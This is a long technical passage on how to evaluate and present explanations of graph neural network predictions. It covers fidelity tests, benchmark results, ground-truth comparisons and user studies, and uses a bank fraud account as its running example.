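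GInX-Eval (2023) changes the model instead of the test, retraining it on graphs with edges removed so that such graphs are no longer unfamiliar. The scores then describe the retrained model, not the one that raised the alert. Partly because of the distribution problem, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) relies mainly on agreement with human-annotated explanations, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, though it also reports fidelity.

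### Two ways to remove an edge

Software can remove a payment by deleting the edge and letting the GNN recompute everything that depends on the number of neighbours, or by keeping the edge and setting its message to zero. These two methods can give opposite results.

Deleting a payment and silencing it have the same effect in a model that adds up messages, as T's does. Suppose instead that the model averaged the senders' risk values and computed p = sigmoid(−3 + 3 × average). The average over A, B and C is 1.5, so p is again 0.818. Deleting C's payment raises the average to 2 and p to 0.953. Silencing it lowers the average to 1.33 and p to 0.731. C's fidelity+ is therefore −0.135 with deletion and 0.087 with silencing.

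Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, tested how much the choice between deleting and silencing an edge matters in practice. They ranked the edges in each graph twice, once using deletion and once using silencing. Both rankings came from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each edge as all the edges go from absent to fully present. They then scored both rankings with both kinds of removal, on nine datasets with whole-graph labels. For GIN, which adds messages, the two kinds of removal gave the same results, as their theory predicts. For GCN and an attention network, they had usable results for 11 combinations of dataset and model. In nine of these, each ranking scored better than the other when the test used the kind of removal that had produced it.

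An evaluator can therefore change which explainer scores higher by changing only the test. The scores of PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer also differed between the two tests in seven of the 11 combinations. Its mask works like silencing, whereas most fidelity tests delete edges. Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either test is the right one. For a bank, deletion fits the question "Would the model have flagged this account if the payment had never happened?", and silencing fits "How much did the model use its information about this sender?"

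They also found that results can change with the scale of the output. For example, with D and E present, removing A's payment still lowers T's total risk by 2, as in the original graph, but hardly changes the probability. For alerts with very high scores, a team should look at the model's raw score before the sigmoid (the logit) as well as the probability.

### Scores that mislead

Some evaluations score a mask that the analyst never sees. Suppose GNNExplainer gives A's payment a mask value of 1 and B's and C's a value of 0.45 each. With the payments weighted this way, p is 0.531 and the flag stays. But with a threshold of 0.5, the analyst sees only A's payment, which gives p = 0.269 and no flag. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) measured how often the model's prediction changed on BA-Shapes when masks were cut down to a final subgraph.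 It changed in 19 per cent of cases for GNNExplainer and 18 per cent for PGExplainer. For the top node of the house pattern, with a limit of six edges, GNNExplainer's figure was 66 per cent. CF-GNNExplainer's overall figure was 39 per cent, but this is less of a concern because it looks for edges that are necessary, not sufficient. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend rerunning the model on the final subgraph and moving to the next-best explanation if the prediction has changed.

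Another mistake is to score the true label instead of the predicted one. If T's owner is honest, the probability of the true label is 0.182 on the full graph and 0.924 without A and B, so the best explanation of the alert would have a fidelity+ of −0.742. If half of a bank's alerts were false alarms of this kind, a perfect explainer could average zero. Zheng and colleagues' formulas use the dataset's label, which makes little difference for models that are almost always right but more for one that is 82 per cent accurate. Di Mauro and colleagues avoid the problem by always scoring the class the model predicted on the original graph.

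A score also means little without a random baseline. An explainer that returned A and C would have a fidelity+ of 0.549, which is worse than chance, because picking two of T's three payments at random gives 0.613 on average. A and B, at 0.742, beat chance by 0.129. In the benchmark from *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an explanation has to support the prediction better than random evidence does.

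Papers don't even use the metric names consistently. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes fidelity+ as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, which most papers call fidelity−. Its version also counts only changes of label, so a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would not register if the label stayed the same. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes calculating fidelity+ by adding the highest-scoring elements one by one to an empty input. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check the formula behind each.

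### What the benchmarks found

GraphFramEx used fidelity instead of known answers to compare explainers on real graphs rather than artificial ones. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compared seven factual and four counterfactual explainers, and was the first benchmark to include counterfactual ones. The two main weaknesses it found were that explanations changed when the researchers added noise to the graph and that many counterfactuals were not feasible in practice.

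*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and other Italian institutions, compared eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. The tasks covered predictions about nodes and edges in five datasets, including citations, software developers and film ratings, but no payments. To calculate the main measure, pertinence, the benchmark removes edges in the order the explainer ranks them until the prediction changes, and does the same in random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output more than a random order has. A matching measure for features replaces their values with values from other cases.

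These are the averages for classifying nodes, the task closest to flagging accounts.

| Explainer | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, features | Edges removed before the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 0.58 | 39.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 | 39.6 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.75 | 0.87 | 43.1 |
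| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

Input×Gradient, one of the simplest methods in the table, multiplies each input by the slope of the model's output with respect to that input. For T, this takes a single pass through the model and ranks the inputs correctly, with 0.298 for A and B and 0.075 for C. In the benchmark, it took about 0.01 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.87 seconds for GNNExplainer. Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default for most graph tasks.

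GNNExplainer did well on features but barely better than chance on edges, and its edge scores on the other three kinds of task ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Nerini and colleagues attribute the low edge scores to its lack of access to the model's internals. That can't be the full reason, because GNNExplainer also computes gradients through the model. It looks for edges that preserve the prediction, whereas pertinence tests which edges the prediction depends on. GNNExplainer's default settings can also leave the mask values too close together to rank the edges properly. The gap looks smaller in the last column of the table, where following GNNExplainer's ranking took about 43 removals to change the prediction, compared with 37 for the best method. These averages varied widely between datasets and models.

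Pertinence counts ties as failures, which can push scores below 0.5. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still treat 0.5 as the score of a random ranking and advise rejecting anything lower. Following that advice would mean rejecting even the best possible ranking for T. That ranking starts with A or B, and removing either one changes the prediction at once. A random order starts with C a third of the time and ties with the best ranking otherwise, so the best ranking scores 0.33. Random rankings of T's payments score 0.22 on average. A bank should calculate the random score on its own data instead of assuming it is 0.5.

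The benchmark leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX because they did not meet its requirements on software licences and on explaining both edges and features. The best evidence for SubgraphX is still its developers' own comparison on molecules.

The ranking of explanation methods often depends on the measure. In this benchmark, GNNExplainer is second from last on edges and third on features, while Deconvolution is near the top on edges and near the bottom on features. In Tan and colleagues' results, CF-GNNExplainer is far ahead of GNNExplainer on necessity but far behind on sufficiency. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) found that Integrated Gradients came first of four methods on one measure of agreement with known cancer genes and last on another. Nerini and colleagues report that pertinence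 agrees with the number of removals needed, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same sequence of deletions.

A bank therefore cannot rely on any published ranking to choose an explainer. The benchmarks do provide a fast baseline, Input×Gradient, which a slower explainer should outperform to justify the extra computing time.

### Checking one deployed model

A fraud team can run the following checks on its own model before it shows explanations to analysts.

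1. Write down what the test measures. Use the class the model predicted, choose between deleting edges and silencing them, and decide whether to report probabilities, logits or both. If a relation such as a shared device has no direction, remove it in both directions at once.

2. Draw a sample of alerts. Nerini and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 cases for a first look and 200 to 500 before live use, spread across the model's confidence levels. A fraud team should include plenty from the band that analysts review, along with known false alarms.

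3. Fix the size of the explanation at what an analyst will see, for instance five payments, and use the same size for every method. Apply the threshold first, then confirm that the model still flags the account when it receives only those payments. Repeat the test at one or two other sizes, since a method can win at five payments and lose at ten.

4. Score some baselines at the same size. These should include at least 30 random selections per alert, the payments from the most connected senders, and Input×Gradient. The second is a centrality baseline. If an explainer only matches it, the explainer may be doing little more than naming busy accounts, such as a large employer or a payment processor, which a database query could do. The largest payments make another useful baseline.

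5. Compute both fidelities for each alert and compare every method with the baselines on that same alert. An average can hide a method that works on most accounts and fails on those with hundreds of payments. For 200 alerts, 30 random selections and two fidelities take 12,000 runs of the model, fewer than the 20,000 needed to run GNNExplainer once on each alert at 100 steps. Then compute the robust versions. If they reverse the order of two methods, out-of-distribution graphs may have decided the first result, and the team should not choose between the methods on fidelity alone.

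6. Rerun any explainer that has a random start, using at least five seeds on the same trained model, and count how many of the five payments stay the same. Comparing the raw mask values is too lenient. Nerini and colleagues' stability measure scales two masks to the same length and subtracts half the distance between them from 1, and GNNExplainer scored 0.96 on edges in the node-classification tasks. But with PyTorch Geometric's starting values on a 1,000-node graph, two random masks would score about 0.98 before any optimisation, because nearly all their values are close to 0.5.

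7. Decide what to show. If the slower explainer does not beat Input×Gradient, use Input×Gradient. If nothing clearly beats random selection, leave the graph explanation off the analyst's screen. Repeat the checks whenever the team retrains the model or the pattern of payments changes.

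## Checking an explanation against a known answer

Researchers often judge an explainer by comparing its output with a known answer, such as a pattern they planted in artificial data, a set of nodes that experts rated as important, or a documented laundering ring. A match shows that the explanation is plausible, but it shows faithfulness only if the model relied on the known answer, which is hard to establish. *Zorro* compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the trained model what it was thinking.

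### The planted-motif test

In the standard test, researchers add known motifs to a graph, such as the house-shaped motifs in BA-Shapes, and train a GNN on it. They then score how well an explainer's edge weights identify the motifs' edges, usually with AUC, which depends on how those edges rank against the others. GNNExplainer's 2019 scores came from this test.

AUC can be high for a poor explanation when the motif is a small part of the graph. Suppose a computation graph has 1,000 edges, six of them in the house, and an explainer ranks 20 wrong edges first and the six right ones next. The AUC is 0.98, but an analyst shown the top six edges would see none of the house. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the highest-ranked edges are correct. In this example it would be about 0.14. They calculated both scores for GNNExplainer,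 along with the share of the motif that appears when the explanation has six or 20 edges.

| Node explained | AUC | Precision-recall AUC | Motif found, 6 edges | Motif found, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 65% | 98% |
| Middle of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 51% | 82% |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 57% | 75% |
| In a six-node ring | 0.71 | 0.55 | 52% | 97% |

Both motifs have six edges, so the six-edge column shows results for a user who already knows the right size. A 20-edge explanation usually includes most of the motif, but at least 14 of its edges are not part of the motif.

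### When the planted motif is the wrong answer

A better score against the known answer doesn't show that an explanation is better if that answer is wrong. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) identifies several ways this can happen, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises them.

The model may never have used the motif. GNNs contain bias terms, constants that can make one class the default. The −3 in the model for account T, for example, makes "honest" the answer for any account without risky payments. If researchers planted a salary pattern in honest accounts and a ring of transfers in fraudulent ones, a GNN could learn to detect only the ring and classify every other account as honest. An explainer applied to an honest account could not find the salary pattern, because the model had not used it. A GNN could take the same shortcut on BA-2Motifs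 by detecting only the houses or only the rings.

The model may also need only part of the motif. In the version of T's graph with the extra senders D and E, an answer key might list all four risky payments, but any two are enough to trigger the flag. An explainer that returned only the payments from A and B would miss half the key, even though those two payments are a sufficient explanation.

Some planted answers are too easy to find. Faber and colleagues point out that a trivial rule, such as choosing the nearest nodes, can score well without using the model. In BA-Shapes, the edges that touch a middle node or its direct neighbours include all six edges of the house. For a top or bottom node, they include five of the six. The rule also picks up some edges outside the house, but an explainer that favours nearby edges for any reason will benefit from this overlap. Personalized PageRank is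 another such rule. It scores nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps restarting at the explained node.

The last two objections concern the GNN. If it predicts poorly, the motif may be missing from the explanation because of the GNN rather than the explainer. And if its design makes it use nodes outside the motif, no explainer can faithfully return the motif alone. For example, when a GNN averages the messages from a node's neighbours, every neighbour outside the motif changes the average.

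Himmelhuber and colleagues found evidence of the partial-motif problem in BA-Shapes. For nodes in the middle of a house, the top triangle or the bottom square alone led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. For nodes at the top, predictions from the whole house were almost as uncertain as predictions from the node alone, with an average entropy of 1.21 against 1.25. They suggest trying several candidate motifs on the trained GNN and using the one that best supports the correct prediction as the answer key. This fits the key to the model but still assumes that the true answer is among the candidates.

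Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems. Even so, *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed true explanation.

### Allowing for several right answers

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues responded to these objections in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) with GraphXAI, a software library for testing explainers. Its generator, ShapeGGen, produces artificial graphs with planted answers and lets users vary the size of the motif, the number of links per node and how informative the features are. They designed the generator to avoid redundant answers, weak models and answers that a trivial method can recover. They also score random explanations for comparison.

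GraphXAI measures accuracy with the Jaccard index,

correct / (correct + surplus + missing),

where "correct" counts the elements that the explanation shares with the key, "surplus" those only in the explanation and "missing" those only in the key. If a prediction has several valid explanations, GraphXAI compares the output with each and keeps the best score. In the graph with D and E, an explainer that returned B and D would score 1/3 against a key of A and B. If the key listed all six pairs of risky payments, it would score 1.

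This solves the problem of redundant evidence when researchers can list every valid answer. However, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a GNN trained on the data may learn a rationale that isn't in the answer key.

None of the eight explainers tested was best on every measure. SubgraphX did best on average on ShapeGGen's node-classification data, with accuracy about two and a half times that of the other methods. All eight did much worse when the planted shape was larger. On a scale of unfaithfulness from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.75 for houses and about 0.30 for triangles. Part of this gap may come from the test, which kept only the top 25 per cent of elements. In a neighbourhood of 12 edges, that is three edges, enough for a triangle but only half a house.

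Two other results matter for fraud detection. Explanations were 56 per cent more faithful when linked nodes tended to share a label than when they tended to differ, so they may be less faithful if fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers. For node features, the most faithful method scored only 0.001 better than a random explanation.

### Fraud experts' ratings at eBay

Real fraud data has no planted motif, so researchers have to ask experts what matters. Rao, Zhang and colleagues, from eBay and ETH Zurich, did this in *xFraud* (2022) for a GNN that scores purchases on eBay. Its graph links each transaction to the buyer, email address, shipping address and payment method. The researchers picked 41 test transactions at random, 18 fraudulent and 23 legitimate, and took the group of nodes and edges connected to each, which they call a community. The communities had 82 edges on average.

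Five experts rated how important each node was to the prediction about the central transaction, using 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high. At least two experts rated each node. They could see only information about nodes, so they did not rate edges. The researchers gave each edge the average rating of the two nodes it joins. The experts agreed only moderately. Their average agreement score was 0.53, with pairs ranging from 0.31 to 0.77, while random ratings scored about zero.

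Rao and colleagues compared these ratings with the explainer's edge weights using a hit rate:

hit rate = (edges in both top-k lists) / k.

If the experts' top five edges and the explainer's top five have two in common, the hit rate is 0.4. Ties in the experts' ratings can lower this score even when the explainer picks only top-rated edges. On average, about 21 edges per community shared the highest expert rating, so the researchers drew the experts' list at random from the tied edges 100 times and averaged the results. In a community with exactly 21 tied edges, an explainer that chose five of them would average only 0.24.

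The researchers also tested centrality measures, which use only the shape of the graph. One of them, edge betweenness, counts how many of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes run along an edge. They then built hybrids that use a weighted sum of the edge betweenness and GNNExplainer scores. They set the weights on 21 communities, by ridge regression or grid search, and held out the other 20 for testing. These are the hit rates on the held-out communities.

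| Edges compared | Edge betweenness | GNNExplainer | Hybrid, ridge regression | Hybrid, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.455 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.456 |
| Top 10 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.787 |
| Top 20 | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.963 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that there is "strong agreement" between people and the explainer. They support this in an appendix by comparing GNNExplainer with random weights. Across all 41 communities, GNNExplainer's hit rate was 0.445 at top 5 and 0.692 at top 10, against 0.127 and 0.454 for random weights. The 0.127 looks too low. Doubling the length of the lists can at most double the expected hit rate of a random ranking, so 0.454 at top 10 implies at least 0.227 at top 5. GNNExplainer's hit rate at top 5 would then be about twice the random one instead of three and a half times.

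The comparison with centrality weakens the claim more. At top 5, 11 of the 13 centrality measures matched the experts better than GNNExplainer did, and at top 20 all 13 did. The differences are tiny, so the result is best treated as a tie. But centrality measures ignore the model, so they cannot show what it used, and they still agreed with the experts just as well as GNNExplainer did. The experts may have rated well-connected nodes near the transaction as important. Rao and colleagues note that GNNExplainer gives its highest weights to edges close to the explained node, so distance would have been another useful baseline.

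The longer lists are even less informative. For the top 25 edges, random weights had a hit rate of 0.791, which means that many communities had so few edges that any list of 25 would include most of them.

The evidence for the hybrids is also weak. The hybrid that scored 0.811 at top 10 beat edge betweenness by about 0.3 of an edge per community. On the 21 communities used to set its weights, it scored 0.608, below edge betweenness at 0.658, so its gain on the other 20 may be luck. The grid-search hybrid beat edge betweenness at top 5 by 0.0001 before rounding. At top 20, the grid search gave GNNExplainer a weight of zero, which left edge betweenness alone, yet the two scores still differed by 0.0007. That difference is larger than the gain at top 5 and probably comes from random tie-breaking.

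Even a perfect explainer should not be expected to match the experts on every case, because the detector was wrong about 14 of the 41 transactions, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well include evidence that an expert would dismiss. The researchers' version of GNNExplainer also used the true label in its loss, so for those 14 transactions it searched for evidence supporting the true label rather than the one the detector predicted.

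### Documented laundering rings

Simulated payment data comes with known answers, so checking an explanation does not depend on experts' opinions. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial IBM dataset of about 5.1 million transactions among 519,000 accounts. About 0.1 per cent of the transactions are illicit, and the dataset records which laundering pattern many of them belong to. The researchers trained three GNNs to flag individual illicit payments. To test an explanation of one illicit payment, they used the other payments in the same laundering ring as the correct answer.

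They removed ring payments beyond the model's reach from the known answer and let each method select as many payments as remained. They compared GNNExplainer with the GNN's own attention weights and with random selection from the same neighbourhood. They tested 35 payments, five for each of seven patterns, and excluded an eighth pattern because none of its ring payments were within reach. These are the average Jaccard scores for the best GNN, as percentages.

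| Pattern | Share of ring within reach | GNNExplainer | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in: many accounts pay one | 100 | 34.8 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Fan-out: one account pays many | 100 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Cycle: money returns to its source | 88 | 18.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Scatter-gather: money splits up, then merges | 100 | 19.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Gather-scatter: money merges, then splits up | 100 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
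| Random: no fixed shape | 54 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| Stack: several layers of accounts | 24 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 21.4 | 10.5 | 1.0 |

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods on the same cases, to check whether these differences could be due to chance. GNNExplainer beat attention (p = 0.0003) and random selection (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹). Attention also clearly beat random selection. The abstract mentions both baselines but gives figures only for the comparison with random selection, 21.4 against 1.0 per cent. GNNExplainer's overall score was about twice attention's, but it scored lower than attention on gather-scatter for all three GNNs.

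Although the results are significant, the explanations are not accurate enough to use. On average, about 31 per cent of the payments that GNNExplainer selected belonged to the ring, so an analyst who followed up ten of them would waste time on about seven. The published results also contain an error for the stack pattern, where the average Jaccard score (4.1 per cent) is higher than the average precision (3.7 per cent). The Jaccard score cannot be higher, because surplus payments lower both scores and missing payments lower only the Jaccard score.

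Shahbazi and colleagues did not test a simple baseline that uses the graph's shape. In a fan-in ring, the missing payments all go to the same account as the payment under review, so a database query for other payments into that account would find them all, perhaps along with some legitimate ones. The eBay results show why such a baseline is needed, since random selection from a large neighbourhood is easy to beat.

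The study calls its measure faithfulness, but it measures agreement with documented rings, which is plausibility. GNNExplainer's average score was 11.5 per cent for the weakest of the three GNNs, 14.0 for the middle one and 21.4 for the best. The explainer and the known answers were the same for all three, so the lower scores probably reflect models that relied less on the rings rather than less faithful explanations. The researchers also chose which payments to explain by their true label, not by the model's prediction. At its best threshold, the weakest model catches only 31 per cent of illicit payments, so many of its explanations may concern payments it would not have flagged.

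### Planted signals in gene networks

Higgins and colleagues planted a different kind of answer, making the label depend on the feature values of chosen nodes instead of the shape of the graph. The other nodes contain only random noise, so an accurate GNN must be using at least some of the chosen ones. The graphs have eight to 12 nodes and imitate a single important gene, a hub gene with its neighbours, a pathway of five genes that rise or fall together, and a cascade in which the signal grows from gene to gene.

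The table compares GNNExplainer with Integrated Gradients, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (which passes the prediction back through the GNN's layers) and saliency (the slope of the output with respect to each input). For each method, it gives the share of the total importance score that fell on the correct nodes.

| Planted signal | Integrated Gradients | Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
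|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and neighbours | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The pathway and the cascade each include five of 12 nodes, so giving every node the same importance would score 0.42. GNNExplainer scored only slightly higher, although its top-ranked node on the pathway was always correct. This fits a method that searches for just enough evidence to keep the prediction. The planted evidence is also redundant, since any one neighbour of the hub gene reveals the label. Each neighbour moves up or down by 2.0, while the noise is typically about 0.3. When the signal was in a single gene, GNNExplainer ranked that gene first in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for saliency and 70 per cent for the other two methods.

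The researchers then trained a GNN on 1,222 breast cancer samples, using a protein interaction network, and checked whether the explanations favoured the neighbourhoods of four well-known cancer genes. Integrated Gradients concentrated importance there by a factor of 4.4 to 11.2. GNNExplainer's factor was below 0.3 for all four genes, so it put less importance there than elsewhere.

Well-connected genes again complicate the result, because the hub scores from Integrated Gradients rose with a gene's number of links (rank correlation 0.72). When Higgins and colleagues removed the effect of links, BRCA1, one of the four cancer genes, fell from 900th to 2,037th. They call for comparisons with genes that have similar numbers of links. The top 100 genes from Integrated Gradients were mostly involved in building proteins, which the researchers consider less relevant than cancer-specific signalling.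 But if tumour cells build proteins at a different rate from healthy ones, the GNN could have used that difference, and the answer key would be incomplete.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When an explanation disagrees with the known answer, the explainer may have failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or the known answer may be incomplete. The agreement score doesn't distinguish between these causes. To do so, researchers can run the fidelity tests on both the known answer and the explanation, cut to the same size. They should first check that the known answer lies within the model's computation graph, since the model cannot have used anything outside it.

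| Result of the fidelity tests | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| The known answer scores clearly higher | The explainer missed evidence that the model used |
| The explanation scores clearly higher | The model used a shortcut, or the key is incomplete |
| Both score well | The prediction has more than one valid explanation |
| Neither beats a random selection | The evidence is spread widely, or removing edges has made the graph too unusual for the test to work |

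For example, suppose the answer key for T is C's payment, but the explainer returns A's. A's payment has a fidelity+ of 0.440 and C's has 0.087, which shows that the explainer is right about the model. If the key were A's payment and the explainer returned C's, the same numbers would show that the explainer had failed.

Tan and colleagues found that explainers that scored well on necessity and sufficiency also tended to match the known answers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, which gives some support to this kind of check. The scores and the known answers can still disagree on individual cases, and out-of-distribution graphs can distort the fidelity scores, so a close result is not conclusive.

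Distinguishing a shortcut from an incomplete answer key requires new cases in which the unexpected evidence appears without the known answer. Fidelity can't distinguish them, because the model relies on that evidence either way. For T, a bank could look for accounts that A and B have paid but that have no link to the ring. If the model flags these accounts and investigators find that they are legitimate, the model has learned a shortcut. If many turn out to be fraudulent, A and B belong in the key. The labels have to come from investigations, because the model's own flags would repeat its mistake.

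## Showing graph explanations to people

GNNExplainer returns node numbers and edge weights, which mean little to an analyst. Software has to turn them into a diagram, a table or a few sentences. Each step can remove information the analyst needs or add information the model never used.

### From edge weights to a screen

Suppose GNNExplainer gives mask values of 0.72 to A's payment to T, 0.71 to B's and 0.28 to C's. The software first needs a cut-off to decide which payments to show. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025), which presents a tool for explaining computer intrusion alerts, offers a rule of thumb: edges above about 0.7 are critical, those between 0.3 and 0.7 contribute moderately, and those below 0.3 are probably irrelevant. Under this rule the analyst sees A and B, which is the right answer for T.

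The rule works only if the explainer's settings suit it. PyTorch Geometric's defaults can leave all three of T's payments just above 0.7, and the 2019 paper's settings can leave all three below 0.7. In a real example from Singh and Mukherjea's *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025), GNNExplainer scored a paper's links to its four neighbours in a citation network at 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73. These scores are close to the highest that PyTorch Geometric's defaults can reach from a starting value of 0.5, so they may reflect the number of steps more than any difference between the links.

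Another option is to show a fixed number of items. *GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) shows seven nodes and seven features, citing a 1956 psychology paper on how much people can take in at once. This keeps the screen readable but can hide equally good evidence. If the explanation for the graph with D and E showed only two senders, an analyst who found both innocent might clear T without seeing the other two.

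A cut-off also hides how certain the scores are. One of the three explainers in PROVEX estimates the uncertainty of each edge's score, but Dhanuka and Rastogi do not yet include these estimates in the analyst's report, so two edges scored 0.8 look the same even if one score is much less certain.

The software then replaces node numbers with names. Analysts need the names, but a name can reveal information that the model may not have had. If the screen shows A as a payroll company, the analyst may conclude that the model treats payroll companies as risky, when the model received only a risk value of 2 for A. Showing that value beside the name would make the basis for the prediction clearer. If the software groups several accounts under one customer's name, the analyst can no longer tell which account's payment mattered.

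Times and amounts help an analyst find a payment, but T's model uses neither. If the screen shows that A paid £900 at 3 a.m., the analyst may assume that the hour contributed to the flag. The software should therefore mark which details the model received. Summaries can also lose the order of events. In PROVEX's example output, the edge from a web server to a command shell has a weight of 0.85 and a count of 12. The row doesn't show which of the 12 events mattered most, or whether they came before or after the other suspicious activity.

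The last step is to link each item to its raw record. The record may have changed since the model scored the account, for example because the bank refunded the payment or corrected the sender's details. The link should therefore open a copy saved at the time of scoring, with later changes shown separately. Raw records also contain fields that the model never received, so the analyst needs to see which fields it used.

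For T, the finished explanation could read: "The model gives this account an 82 per cent probability of fraud. Without A's payment of £900 on 3 March, the figure would be 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent threshold. The same is true of B's payment of £650 on 5 March. Without one other payment, not shown here, the figure would be 73 per cent." The dates and amounts identify the payments, and the percentages come from rerunning the model. The explanation omits mask values because an analyst could not act on a number like 0.72.

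### Studies of people who saw GNN explanations

Researchers need to measure preference, understanding and decision quality separately, because a person can like an explanation without understanding the model, or understand the model and still decide the case wrongly. To test understanding, a researcher could ask participants whether the model would still flag T without B's payment. To test decision quality, the researcher would need to give participants cases with known outcomes and count the correct decisions.

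Cedro and Martens measured which explanations people preferred, as did Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *GNNXEMPLAR*. Liu and colleagues asked people how far they accepted different subgraphs as explanations, then designed their own explainer around the answers. Only *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, which introduces a GNN called TxGNN, reports how accurately professionals judged cases.

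| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedro and Martens | 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners | Rate explanations on eight statements | GNNExplainer's output, a written narrative, or both |
| Armgaan and colleagues | 60 people | Choose the better format, five times each | Text or a subgraph |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 people who had used Google Scholar | Rate subgraphs and possible causes | Subgraphs that reproduced the prediction well or badly |
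| *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* | 12 clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists | Judge whether 16 drug predictions were right | With or without an explanation |

Cedro and Martens gave GNNExplainer's output to GPT-4o and asked it to write a short narrative explaining each prediction. The graph neural networks predicted whether a basketball player earned more than the median salary and how highly viewers rated a film. On a five-point scale, participants gave the narratives 4.3 for understandability, compared with 3.3 for GNNExplainer's subgraph and feature scores. The narratives also scored higher on satisfaction, convincingness and suitability for communicating a prediction. The differences in trust, insight, confidence and willingness to use the method were not statistically significant. Participants rated the narrative and subgraph together higher than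 the subgraph alone on all eight measures, and 19 of the 20 called the narratives a useful addition.

A convincing narrative can still misrepresent the explanation. For one basketball player, the most important feature was the position "power forward-center", at 0.615, but the narrative left it out and began with "small forward", at 0.599. It also added reasons that GNNExplainer had not supplied, saying that small forwards are versatile and often earn more, and treating the number of games played as a sign of competence. A narrative about T could likewise attribute the prediction to a payment's timing when the model had used only the sender's risk value. Participants rated how convincing the text was, but the survey did not test whether they could spot such additions.

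Armgaan and colleagues' explainer produces rules for a whole class. It picks representative nodes and has a language model write a rule as computer code. The language model revises the code where the rule's predictions differ from the GNN's, then translates it into plain English. In their comparison of text with subgraphs, participants chose text 200 times out of 300, and 45 of the 60 people chose it more often than the subgraph. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a question with a deliberately small and simple subgraph, and was not statistically significant there. People might therefore accept a diagram of T's three payments as readily as text, but probably not a diagram of 300 payments.

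A class-level rule also omits the details of the individual case. Armgaan and colleagues give a hypothetical rule that fraudulent accounts have small average transactions, more than ten transactions a week and neighbours that transact at a different rate. An analyst could understand this rule immediately but would not learn from it which senders to investigate. Their rules matched the GNN's predictions for 78 to 93 per cent of test nodes, depending on the dataset, so for some accounts the rule would not match the model's prediction.

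To avoid bias, Liu and colleagues told participants that they were evaluating a search engine for academic papers. For each of five papers, participants saw the full citation graph and two possible explanation subgraphs, along with charts of the GNN's predictions for each. They accepted a subgraph more readily when it reproduced the model's original prediction, and most readily when removing part of it also changed the prediction a lot. The p-values were very small, but the 100 ratings came from only ten people, so they are weaker evidence than ratings from 100 different people.

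This result suggests that the charts would be useful on an alert screen, because they let participants see when a subgraph failed to reproduce the prediction. Participants could not have seen this from edge weights alone. An analyst who saw that C's payment alone gives T a probability of 8 per cent would have good reason to reject C as the explanation. However, the study did not test whether participants understood the model, because they could compare the charts without working out how it would respond to a new case.

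### Experts in drug repurposing

*molIEreVIS* describes two systems that help experts assess GNN predictions in drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. DrugExplorer shows paths through a network of medical facts, either one by one or grouped by type. HypoChainer lets experts ask a language model why the GNN made a prediction, and bases the answer on links in the network.

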